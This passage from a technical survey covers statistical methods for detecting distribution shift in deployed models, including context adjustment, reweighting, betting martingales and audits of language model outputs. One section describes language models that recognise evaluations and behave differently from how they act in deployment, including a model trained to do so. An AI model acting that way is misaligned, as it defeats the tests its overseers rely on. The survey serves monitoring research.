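The scores of a deployed model depend on what users ask as well as on the model. A test can therefore raise a correct alarm about a model that has not changed. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers to coding requests receive a high score, compared with 1% of its answers to chat requests. The evaluation set was 80% coding and 20% chat, and in use the mix moves to 50/50:

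| | Coding | Chat | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference outputs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| High scores among them | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Deployed outputs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| High scores among them | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The overall rate of high scores rises from 0.28% to 0.55%. If the reference rate is known, the count in 10,000 outputs has a standard deviation of about 5.3, so a count of 55 is about 5 standard deviations above the expected 28. The distribution of scores has changed, but the model answers each kind of request as before.

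A change in the mix of requests can also hide a fault. If coding rose to 95% of requests while the rate of high scores doubled for both kinds, 10,000 outputs would contain about 29 high scores, almost the same as at evaluation.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, give the example of a model that identifies skin lesions. The ages of its patients vary a lot during the day, but this does not harm the model's performance because its training data covered all ages. The hospital wants an alarm when a camera malfunctions, but not whenever older patients arrive. A variable like age or request type, whose distribution is allowed to change without triggering an alarm, is called a context.

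The unadjusted count still matters, because users now see twice as many high-scoring outputs whatever the cause. A team should probably run both tests, one on the raw scores to measure what users receive and one adjusted for context to check the model. It should also choose contexts with care, because a tenfold rise in misuse will not trigger the adjusted test if "attempted misuse" is one of the contexts.

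### Testing within each type of request

The simplest adjustment is to compare coding outputs only with coding outputs and chat outputs only with chat outputs. In the example, the analyst expects 5 and 50 high scores in the two groups and finds those numbers.

This stratified test can also be more sensitive. Suppose a fault triples the rate of high scores in coding, so that 15 coding outputs score high instead of 5. Across all requests, 65 outputs score high where the new mix predicts 55, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. Within coding alone, the p-value is 0.0002, or 0.0005 after a Bonferroni correction for two types. If the reference rate is estimated from only 8 high scores in 8,000 coding outputs, the corrected p-value is 0.017, which still triggers an alarm at the 5% level.

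To search the whole tail, the analyst can calculate each output's tail probability u within its own type and pool the results. If scores within each type haven't changed, u is uniform for every type, so the mix of types no longer matters. With a finite reference sample, a permutation test that shuffles labels only within each type gives the correct level. But pooling changes which outputs count as extreme, because the same score can put a coding answer in the top 0.1% of its type and a chat answer only in the top 1%. A team that cares about severity on one fixed scale should count high scores by type and add up the excesses.

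Stratification works when the log records the type of every request, each type has enough outputs, and the distribution of inputs within each type stays the same. Narrower types contain more uniform inputs but fewer outputs. Dividing 10,000 outputs into 50 types leaves an average of 200 per type, too few to reliably estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 within a single type.

### Reweighting the reference

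Instead of dividing the data, the analyst can give each reference output a weight so that the reference mix matches the new one. The weight is the context's share in deployment divided by its share in the reference:

- coding: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- chat: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

The weighted reference contains 8 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 55 high scores per 10,000, the same as the deployment sample. When contexts are numerous or continuous, a domain classifier can estimate the ratio.

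Unequal weights make the reference sample less informative. The usual measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example it is 64% of the original sample size, so 10,000 weighted reference outputs carry as much information as 6,400 unweighted ones.

The loss is greater in the tail because most high scores come from chat, and the reference has only 20 high-scoring chat outputs, each counted 2.5 times. The weighted count of 55 has a standard deviation of 11.3, compared with 7.4 for an unweighted sample of 10,000. The reference therefore estimates the rate of high scores only as precisely as about 4,300 unweighted outputs would.

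This suggests a cruder method that works almost as well. The analyst can keep all 2,000 chat outputs and a random quarter of the coding outputs. These 4,000 outputs have the right mix and nearly match the reweighted reference in the tail. They need no weights, so the ordinary two-sample tests apply.

### How weights affect tail-sensitive tests

Many statistics have a simple weighted version. *Sparse Mixture Models inspired by ANOVA Decompositions* (2021), for instance, adapts the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by weighting the empirical distribution function and replacing the sample size with the effective sample size. The usual critical value is then an approximation that works best when the weights are only weakly related to the scores, but in the request example the two are closely related. An analyst who treated the reference as 6,400 ordinary outputs and tested the rate of high scores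 at a nominal 5% level would raise false alarms about 7.5% of the time. At a nominal 0.1% level, the false alarm rate would be about 0.3%.

Higher criticism and the equal-levels test are affected more, because their critical values assume that the counts in the tail follow a binomial or hypergeometric distribution, and weighted counts do not. Suppose that the 11 most extreme outputs in the pooled data all come from deployment. With two equal samples and no weights, the probability of this is about 1 in 2,000. If only chat requests produce scores this extreme, the comparison is between 5,000 deployed chat outputs and 2,000 reference ones. Each of the 11 then comes from deployment with probability 5/7, and the probability that all 11 do is about 1 in 40.

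Shuffling within types corrects this for any weighted statistic. It doesn't change the number of coding and chat outputs on each side, so the weights stay the same.

It is harder to find the right null distribution when a fitted model supplies the weights. Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, studied this for medical research, where weights make treated and untreated patients comparable. He compared three ways of generating the null distribution, with 2,000 simulated datasets in the main comparisons:

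| Procedure | False alarms with fitted weights |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the group labels and leave each observation's weight as it is | Generally too few |
| Shuffle the labels, then fit the weights again | Sometimes far too many |
| Draw new labels from the fitted model | Generally too few if the model is right, sometimes too many if it is wrong |

Refitting the weights after shuffling can be the worst method, even though it seems the most thorough. The shuffle destroys the relation between group and context, so the refitted weights are nearly equal and the shuffled statistics vary too little. Linden found the first procedure the most reliable, with a false positive rate at about the intended level when the weights came from outside the data. In his simulations, the weighted Anderson–Darling test also remained sensitive to differences in the tails.

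### Testing the conditional distribution

Stratification and reweighting both address a more general null hypothesis, that the distribution of scores given the context is the same in both periods. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that this hypothesis is much harder to test than plain equality. If the context is continuous, any test that keeps its level for all continuous distributions has no more power than that level, so such a test at the 5% level would detect even a huge change at most 5% of the time.

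Two outputs never share exactly the same value of a continuous context, so any difference between the samples could in principle come from scores that vary sharply between neighbouring values, without any change in the model. To give the test power, the analyst has to make an assumption, usually that similar contexts produce similar score distributions. This problem does not arise when the context has a few fixed values, such as coding and chat.

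Lee and colleagues propose two methods that work under such assumptions. One treats each output's source, reference or deployment, as a variable and tests whether it is independent of the score given the context. Existing tests of this kind require the number of deployed outputs to be random, but a monitor fixes it, so the method draws random group sizes and discards a few outputs. With 1,000 outputs in each sample and a tuning parameter of 0.05, it keeps about 91% of the data, according to their formula.

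The other approach is to estimate the ratio of context densities and then compare reweighted samples. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) is an early example, designed to check whether a shift affects only the inputs. Its statistic also uses an estimate of how the outcome depends on the inputs in each period. Lee and colleagues show that this test is a special case of their second framework.

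### Context-aware drift detection

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) turned the conditional hypothesis into a monitoring method in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* and released it in alibi-detect, an open-source Python library. Their null hypothesis is that the reference and deployment data have the same conditional distribution in every context that occurs in deployment. Contexts that occur only in the reference data do not matter, so a batch of night-time photographs can pass the test even if the reference data also include daytime ones.

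The statistic is a conditional version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel-based distance between samples. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a quarter of the deployed contexts.
2. For each of these contexts c, estimate the squared distance between the reference and deployment distributions at c. A regression gives most weight to outputs whose contexts resemble c.
3. Average the distances.

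Cobb and Van Looveren use a method that Rosenbaum proposed in 1984, because an ordinary permutation test would shuffle all the labels and so remove the permitted difference in context. They fit a classifier for the propensity score e(c), the probability that an output with context c comes from deployment. They then relabel each output as "deployment" with probability e(c), recompute the statistic, and repeat this 100 times to obtain a p-value. In the request example, e is 5,000/13,000 = 0.38 for coding and 5,000/7,000 = 0.71 for chat, so each relabelled deployment sample has about the same 50/50 mix as the real one.

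To check the level, they ran each test 100 times on data with only permitted changes and measured the largest gap between the distribution of the p-values and the uniform distribution. For a correct test, this gap is between 0.046 and 0.146 in 95% of cases. The baseline in the third column discards reference observations to match the new contexts, like the crude method above, but uses estimated densities.

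| Permitted change, about 1,000 observations per sample | Context-aware test | Thinned reference | Ordinary MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Spread of the context halved | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| New mix of two unlabelled clusters | 0.15 | 0.32 | – |
| Images from one predicted class of six | 0.08 | 0.89 | – |

A gap of 0.96 means the ordinary test at the 5% level raised a false alarm in at least 96 of the 100 runs. Thinning failed in the last row because it required density estimates in six dimensions. With two known request types, it would require estimates of only two proportions.

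Controlling for context also increased power. In the image experiment, the context was the classifier's prediction. When the images in one of the six classes changed, with 1,024 observations, the test that controlled for context produced a smaller p-value for a run with the change than for a run without it 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary MMD test. When three or more classes changed, the two tests performed about equally well.

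These experiments provide little evidence about rare shifts, because the smallest change they tested affected one class in six. MMD would almost certainly miss a change in a few outputs per thousand. The relabelling method is more promising because it works with any statistic, including higher criticism, but its false-alarm rate would depend on the propensity model. In Linden's comparison, where it is the third procedure, it sometimes gave too many false alarms when that model was wrong. A hundred runs can reveal only large errors in the false-alarm rate and could not distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 8%.

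Cobb and Van Looveren condition on the model's predictions to find unfamiliar images. But a team that wants to know whether the model itself has changed should not condition on anything the model produces, such as answer length, because the test would then treat a fault that lengthens answers as a permitted change.

### Replaying fixed prompts

The most direct way to isolate the model is to send the same prompts through the deployed system at regular intervals and compare the new scores with the original ones. Users' behaviour cannot affect the result, so any difference beyond chance comes from the model, the system around it or the scoring tool.

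Each prompt also serves as its own control. Suppose 28 prompts in 10,000 score high in both runs, and another seven score high only in the new one. Comparing the totals, 35 and 28, gives a p-value of about 0.23. A paired test ignores the 28 prompts that scored high both times and calculates the probability that all seven changes would be increases if increases and decreases were equally likely, which is 1 in 128, or 0.008. Pairing adds almost no statistical power if high scores arise at random and rarely recur on the same prompt.

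Replay misses anything the replayed prompts do not cover. If users begin asking about a new drug and the model answers dangerously, the replay scores will not change. Replay can also miss faults in the path between users and the model. The routing error at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests for one model, so it would have affected about eight of 1,000 replayed prompts, and only if they went through the same servers as users' requests. Replay therefore works only as a supplement to tests on real traffic.

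### Inputs missing from the evaluation

Every comparison with evaluation data requires overlap, meaning that each context that occurs in deployment had some chance of occurring in the reference data. Lee and colleagues assume that the reference and deployment periods have the same range of contexts. Cobb and Van Looveren need only a weaker, one-sided version, which allows the reference data to include contexts that don't occur in deployment.

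If 2% of deployed requests are in a language that the evaluation left out, the weight for that language is 0.02 divided by zero, which is undefined. A statistical package may still produce an answer, for example by treating the new language as similar to an old one, but that answer rests on the assumption, not on data. It is better to report these outputs (200 in every 10,000) separately, have people read the worst of them, and build a new reference for that language. The adjusted test can still run on the other 98%.

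Near-failures are easier to overlook. Suppose one type of request makes up 0.1% of the reference and 5% of the deployment. Its weight is 50, and the effective sample size drops to 29% of the actual size. Only ten of 10,000 reference outputs belong to this type, and each one counts for 0.5% of the weighted total. A single high score among them shifts the tail by nearly as much as the excess of 6 in 1,000 in the running example.

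Capping the weights limits this problem but brings back part of the original one. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* caps them at 5 in its main experiments. With that cap, the rare type would make up about 0.5% of the weighted reference instead of 5%, and the test would count the remaining difference as a shift. Another option is to raise an alarm for lack of overlap, as *WATCH* (2025) does. Its method tolerates moderate changes in the inputs but tests for extreme ones and for changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

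### Models that recognise an evaluation

Overlap can fail even when test prompts and real requests match in topic and language. If a language model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently on the test prompts that produced most of the reference outputs than on real requests. Reweighting cannot correct for this difference, because the reference contains few or no outputs produced when the model detected no sign of a test.

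Suppose a model gives a high-scoring answer to 0.7% of real requests but to only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of the evaluation set. The reference rate, measured on that set, is then 0.22%. In deployment, 10,000 outputs will contain about 70 high scores instead of the 22 expected from the reference rate, although the model has not changed since its release. The discrepancy remains even if coding requests are compared only with coding tests and chat requests only with chat tests.

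There is good evidence that models represent the difference between evaluation and deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the two apart. For each of the six models studied, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes could partly be picking up differences in wording or subject, and the result doesn't show that the models act on the distinction.

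The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this evidence and calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument. It cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that models can often tell when they are being tested, and Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. But it also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when reasoning models mention being tested, this has little effect on what they do. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

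A monitoring team can look for the problem by running a sample of real requests, unaltered, through its evaluation pipeline and comparing the scores with those of the original answers. A difference would show that something in the evaluation setting affects the outputs. Matching scores would be weaker evidence that the setting has no effect, because realistic requests may be the ones that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

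The team could also use an early period of deployment as the reference, so that later samples share its context and the tests can detect later changes. But any difference between evaluation and deployment then becomes part of the baseline, so the team should measure it first. Hua and colleagues found a possible remedy by altering the activations of their specially trained model, which made it act the same way in tests as in ordinary use. This requires access to the activations, which API customers don't have.

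### Errors in the recorded inputs

All the adjustments also require an accurate log of the inputs. Suppose the mix is still 80/20, but a software update records 3,000 of the 8,000 coding requests as chat. The log now shows a 50/50 mix, and the reweighted reference predicts 55 high scores. The actual count is 28, so the model seems to have improved. If the rate of high scores had doubled at the same time, the count would be 56, which would look normal against the predicted 55.

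*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses the confusion between real changes in behavior and data errors in models that use tabular data. One of its examples is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a failed database join fills in zeros. The two causes can look the same in the data, but only a real drop in listening makes subscribers more likely to leave.

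Adjusting for the wrong cause can produce a worse estimate than making no adjustment. The paper estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, under both kinds of change. When subscribers' behaviour had changed, reweighting reduced the estimate's average error from 0.12 to 0.01. When the join had failed, reweighting increased it from 0.09 to 0.16.

One proposed method uses the pipeline's own records, such as flags for failed joins and the age of each data snapshot, to find out what broke. It reproduces that fault in the labelled reference data, then reweights the reference data using only variables that the fault did not affect. Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 4.8 percentage points with no adjustment, 4.0 with reweighting alone and 2.6 with the combined method.

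The combined method was usually the most accurate, but on a set of loan data, the F1 estimate for missing values was better with no adjustment. The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments they were already identified. In practice, identifying faults is a large part of the work. The experiments covered only tabular data. For language models, the equivalent records would include the system prompt version, the retrieval index and the server that handled each request.

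### Whether the change does harm

Detecting a change in the inputs does not show whether the model still performs well on them. Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for input changes and model performance in digital health. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Their first stage looks for a change in the data. If it finds one, the second stage tests whether performance M has fallen by more than a margin τ that clinicians chose beforehand:

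- null hypothesis: M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ
- alternative: M(before) − M(after) > τ

The margin prevents alarms about trivial differences in large samples. If τ is two percentage points, a fall of half a point is acceptable even with a million patients. A third stage is a search for the groups of patients most affected, since an average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correct predictions has changed, which can reveal a local decline when overall accuracy is stable.

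The second stage needs true labels from after deployment, and Dolin and colleagues list the scarcity of these labels as an open problem. They limit the proposal to predictive models and leave language models to future work. Running the second stage only when the first test detects a shift saves labels, but any shift the first test misses is never checked for harm. An ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD test will usually miss a harmful change in a few outputs per thousand.

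## Repeated testing over time, 2020–2026

A monitor that runs a 5% test every day for 30 days has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785). The chance is lower when the tests share data, but it can still be well above 5%. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated this case with no shift in the data. In each simulation, they drew 100 normal values and tested the mean 81 times, first on 20 values and then again after each new one. At least one test raised a false alarm in 23% of the simulations, compared with the 98.4% expected for 81 independent tests.

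A Bonferroni correction over 30 days lowers the significance level of each test to 0.17%. In the running example, an alarm then requires six outputs in the top 0.1% in a day instead of four, and the power of each daily test falls from 92% to about 70%. If the monitoring has no end date, the analyst has to divide the level among infinitely many tests, for instance by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i², so later tests become very strict.

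Sliding windows cause the opposite error. If a window moves forward one output at a time, consecutive tests use almost the same data, so when one test raises no alarm, the next very likely won't either. Cobb and Van Looveren found that single-test thresholds then give false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the nominal one. The monitor loses power, and its users don't know how strongly an alarm indicates a real shift.

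### Two kinds of guarantee

A sequential method can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Alternatively, it can guarantee a minimum for the average number of outputs before a false alarm, called the average run length.

With 1,000 outputs a day, an average run length of 20,000 means a false alarm about every 20 days. If the risk is the same at every output, the chance of at least one in the first 20 days is 63%. That may be acceptable when an alarm only prompts someone to read a few responses. If an alarm takes the model out of service, the team will probably want the first guarantee. Ackerman and colleagues warn that an average run length of 100 can look good in a short experiment but be useless in a long stream.

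The average also doesn't show when false alarms are likely. Cobb and Van Looveren note that a constant threshold can give very different false-alarm probabilities at different times, and they favour thresholds that vary to keep that probability constant.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting provides the first guarantee. The analyst bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true:

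1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Before each output arrives, choose a bet whose average payout is 1 if nothing has changed.
3. Multiply the stake by the payout.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level.

In the running example, she can bet that u ≤ 0.001. The bet multiplies her stake by 7 if the output is that extreme and by 0.994 if it isn't. Each multiplier is the probability of that result when the rate of extreme outputs is 7 in 1,000, divided by its probability when the rate is 1 in 1,000. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 7 + 0.999 × 0.994 = 1.

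Suppose that every 143rd output is extreme:

| Outputs so far | Latest output | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | Ordinary | 0.43 |
| 143 | Extreme | 2.98 |
| 285 | Ordinary | 1.27 |
| 286 | Extreme | 8.86 |
| 428 | Ordinary | 3.76 |
| 429 | Extreme | 26.4, alarm |

This stake is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability of a false alarm, in which a stake starting at 1 reaches 20 without any shift, to 5%. If the probability were higher, the analyst could stop betting whenever the stake reached 20, and her average final stake would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible at fair odds. The bound covers the whole run, so she can check the stake after every output and stop or continue as she likes.

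### The cost in power and delay

The betting test raises an alarm within 1,000 outputs about 88% of the time, compared with 92% for the fixed-size test, and it reaches 92% at about 1,120 outputs. In return, its average wait is only about 490 outputs. The delay depends strongly on the rate of extreme outputs:

| True rate in the top 0.1% | Average outputs before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
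| 7 in 1,000 | 490 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 275 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 110 |
| 50 in 1,000 | 40 |

At rates below about 3 in 1,000, the stake tends to shrink and the test will usually miss the shift. An analyst who doesn't know what rate or cut-off to expect can split her initial stake among several bets and add up the results, and the total is still a martingale. At a rate of 7 in 1,000, splitting the stake equally among four bets requires about 180 extra outputs, if one of the bets suits the shift. Splitting the stake among several cut-offs serves much the same purpose as the search in higher criticism.

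These delays assume that the shift is present from the first output. Before a shift, the stake usually shrinks. After 10,000 unchanged outputs, it is typically around 10⁻¹⁸, and recovering from there takes about 5,700 shifted outputs.

Restarting the bet regularly replaces the first guarantee with the second, a minimum average time between false alarms. A team that resets the stake to 1 every 1,000 outputs will average at least 20 resets between false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new bet at every output and raises an alarm when the sum of all the stakes reaches c, so it averages at least c outputs before a false alarm.

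Change-point models give a similar guarantee without betting. Ackerman and colleagues used one that, after each new score, splits the record at every possible point, runs a two-sample test on each split, and compares the largest statistic with a threshold that rises over time. They applied it to a digit classifier's confidence scores when a digit missing from its training data began to appear. The Cramér–von Mises version had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%, while repeated ordinary t-tests had far higher rates. Detection took longest when the new digit arrived gradually or made up a small share of the images. But in the smallest sudden change they tested, the new digit made up 25% of images, about 40 times the excess in the running example.

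### Bets on the mean

The choice of bet affects detection time more than the sequential method does. *WATCH* uses a payout of 1 + ε(u − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, even the most extreme output multiplies the stake by only 1.5, so seven in a row would raise a stake of 1 to about 17, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Ordinary outputs shrink the stake by about 4% each, and a shift that affects few outputs hardly changes that rate. A much smaller bet of the same form, with ε chosen for this shift, would need about 55,000 outputs to detect it. A fixed-size test of the mean needs about as many (57,000 for 80% power), while the tail bet needs less than a hundredth of that number.

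### What makes a bet fair

The tail bet is fair only if the analyst knows the reference rate. Suppose she uses the highest of 1,000 reference scores as her cut-off and treats the rate of scores above it as 1 in 1,000. In about 4.5% of reference samples, the true rate is above 3.1 in 1,000, and the monitor is then certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

The bet must also be fair given all earlier outputs. If one prompt produces seven identical extreme responses, the first makes the other six predictable, yet all seven together multiply the stake by 7⁷, or about 820,000. As with the fixed-size tests, the analyst should bet on one score per conversation or prompt.

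Conformal test martingales solve the problem of the unknown rate. They compute u by ranking each new output among the reference outputs and all earlier deployed ones, breaking ties at random. If all the outputs are exchangeable, the values of u are independent and uniform, so any fair bet on them is valid.

A drawback of this ranking is that shifted outputs join the comparison group and gradually come to look normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* illustrates this with a shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales could not detect it, because the data were exchangeable. When 100 unshifted observations came first, many of the 50 runs still missed it. The martingales also had little power against slow drift.

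### Conformal martingales for changing inputs

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm when the mix of inputs changes. *WATCH* avoids this by weighting the reference scores to match the new inputs, as in the reweighted tests, before computing u. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the main martingale starts using estimated weights. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. If both raise alarms, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting to work.

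The experiments compared *WATCH* with the error-tracking method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Both had a 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. These are the average delays, in observations, after a change in the relation between inputs and labels:

| Dataset | *WATCH* | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
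| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Unweighted conformal martingales detected the shift just as quickly, so the weights help by preventing unnecessary alarms. The results are probably better than in the earlier simulations because *WATCH* starts with a large set of unshifted data. Its scores measured prediction error, so they required labels, but the theory also allows scores that don't need them.

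The first four versions of the paper overstated the range of conditions under which the weighted values of u are independent. The corrected theorem adds the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. According to the paper, its experiments satisfy this condition. A conversation may violate it, because each prompt responds to the last answer.

### A classifier as the bettor

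Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, bet on whether a neural network can tell new data from old. A correct guess by the network multiplies the stake by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so the stake stays level on average if the network does no better than chance. Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 100 times its starting value limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%.

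Researchers ran one monitor on the inputs and another on the outputs of a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A degraded camera should change only the input images, whereas a new airport should change the steering outputs too. Over 100 trials, the monitors needed an average of 14.9 iterations to detect the degraded camera and 21.7 to detect the new airport. A conformal martingale needed 38.1 and 62.8 iterations, respectively.

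Even if every guess is correct, the stake takes 13 iterations to reach 100, so 14.9 iterations is nearly as fast as this bet allows. But the stake tends to grow only if more than 62% of guesses are correct. With six changed outputs in 1,000, no network could guess correctly more than about 51% of the time, so this monitor could not reliably detect the change.

### Tracking errors with labels

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* tests whether the model's average error has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The method works as follows:

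1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at evaluation.
2. After each labelled deployment output, update a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, which is valid at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the deployed data drift, provided the observations are independent.

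In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received corrupted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Over 50 runs for each corruption, only shifting the digits' position consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. In another experiment, fog on colour photographs consistently raised an alarm only at its highest intensity.

The average error rate since deployment reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 outputs, the average takes about 3,300 more outputs to pass 15%. Restarting the test fixes this, but again with the weaker guarantee.

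For rare shifts, the first bound is the main obstacle. In a simulation with 1,000 evaluation points, it was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate, four times the excess in the running example. An analyst could instead track the share of outputs in the top 0.1%, which needs no labels. If one of 1,000 reference outputs falls in that range, an exact 97.5% upper bound is still about 5.6 in 1,000, so a true rate of 7 in 1,000 would barely exceed it. With ten of 10,000, the bound falls to 1.8 in 1,000.

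### Tracking errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaced the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. These predictions are often poor, but they may still rank outputs fairly well by error size. The method therefore uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, then tracks the share of deployed outputs whose predicted error exceeds it.

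On more than 7,000 simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, tracking this share detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the mean predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The results are not strictly comparable, because each method had its own definition of harm, based on what it would have detected with true labels.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income using 2014 data from one US state, then applied them to other states and years. Tracking the share detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, while tracking the mean detected 1%.

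The false-alarm guarantee requires that outputs with small errors don't cross the cut-off more often than before. This condition held in only about half of the experiments. The excess was often below 0.01. That matters little for large shifts, but 0.01 is more than the entire excess of 0.006 in the running example.

### Time-uniform Kolmogorov–Smirnov bands

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) provides a sequential counterpart of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its confidence band has at least a 95% probability of containing the true distribution function at every score and every time. A monitor can raise an alarm when a known reference distribution function leaves the band.

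To achieve this, the band at a given score widens slightly each time a new observation falls between that score's two nearest neighbours so far. With independent data, the number of times this happens grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of outputs, t, so the width still shrinks towards zero, at a rate of √(ln t / t). Hultberg and colleagues report widths but not an alarm's power to detect a shift. Their formula implies a half-width of about 0.086 at the median after 1,000 outputs, twice that of the fixed-size test.

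The choice between their two versions matters much more in the tail. For a rise from 1 to 7 in 1,000, the basic band would need about 250,000 outputs to exclude the reference curve. The version that adapts to the smaller variance in the tail would need roughly 2,500 if its tuning parameter were set for this shift. That is far fewer than the 36,000 the ordinary one-sided test needs for 80% power, but about five times the average number needed when betting on the right cut-off.

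The bands are valid under any dependence between outputs, but clusters can still cause misleading alarms. The bands estimate the average of each output's distribution given the outputs before it. Once a repeated prompt has produced one extreme response, the next is likely to be extreme too, so this average rises. An alarm would then be correct about the average, even if the model and the overall rate of extreme outputs had not changed.

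## Language model outputs, 2024–2026

Text has no natural order from good to bad, so an analyst must choose a score before running the tests, and that choice limits what they can detect. A toxicity classifier does not measure whether an answer is correct. A judge model can rate almost anything, but usually on a coarse scale. The log-probability of an answer under a reference model measures how typical the answer is of that model's output, so a polite and accurate answer from a different model can get a more extreme score than an insult.

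Most deployed models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers even when nothing has changed. A rate of one bad answer in 1,000 can mean that one prompt in 1,000 always produces a bad answer, or that every prompt does so once in 1,000 attempts. A monitor that sends each prompt once can't distinguish these cases. Within an answer, each token depends on the tokens before it, so a 400-token answer is not 400 independent observations.

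Much of the recent work is on testing whether a company serves the model it advertises, which is a narrower question than whether outputs have become worse. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and customers want to know whether they are getting that model. An auditor with the hardware to run it can generate as much reference data as she likes.

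### Model Equality Testing

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed Model Equality Testing, a two-sample test for distribution shift in model outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts to a company's API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers using the maximum mean discrepancy. The kernel uses the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ.

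Each test in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 to 250 API answers and an equal number of reference answers. The verdict on an endpoint (one provider's version of a model) combines ten tests. Gao and colleagues reported differences among commercial endpoints that served Llama models.

They also considered a composite null hypothesis, which allows several distributions to count as unchanged. Their null hypothesis covered two levels of numerical precision. Later work had to allow for many more legitimate settings, which greatly reduces statistical power.

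### Betting on scores, with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied testing by betting to scores between 0 and 1. For each prompt, the auditor scores one answer from the original model and one from the current model. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, places the bet, and the auditor multiplies her stake by

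[1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)] / e^δ

The values of φ stay strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. The distance between the two score distributions is the largest difference in average φ that any permitted network can produce. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most δ, a tolerance for small changes.

In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, saved ten altered versions of each, and scored their answers with the Perspective API. With δ = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the altered Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself over 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% across 24 runs. That is too few runs to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence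 than the experiment that false alarms are rare.

A tolerance of δ = 0.0038 came from measuring how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. The test was then run on five versions of Llama 3 trained on unrelated tasks, such as writing code, each of which had become more toxic on average. At low tolerances, the test detected a shift in all five in every run.

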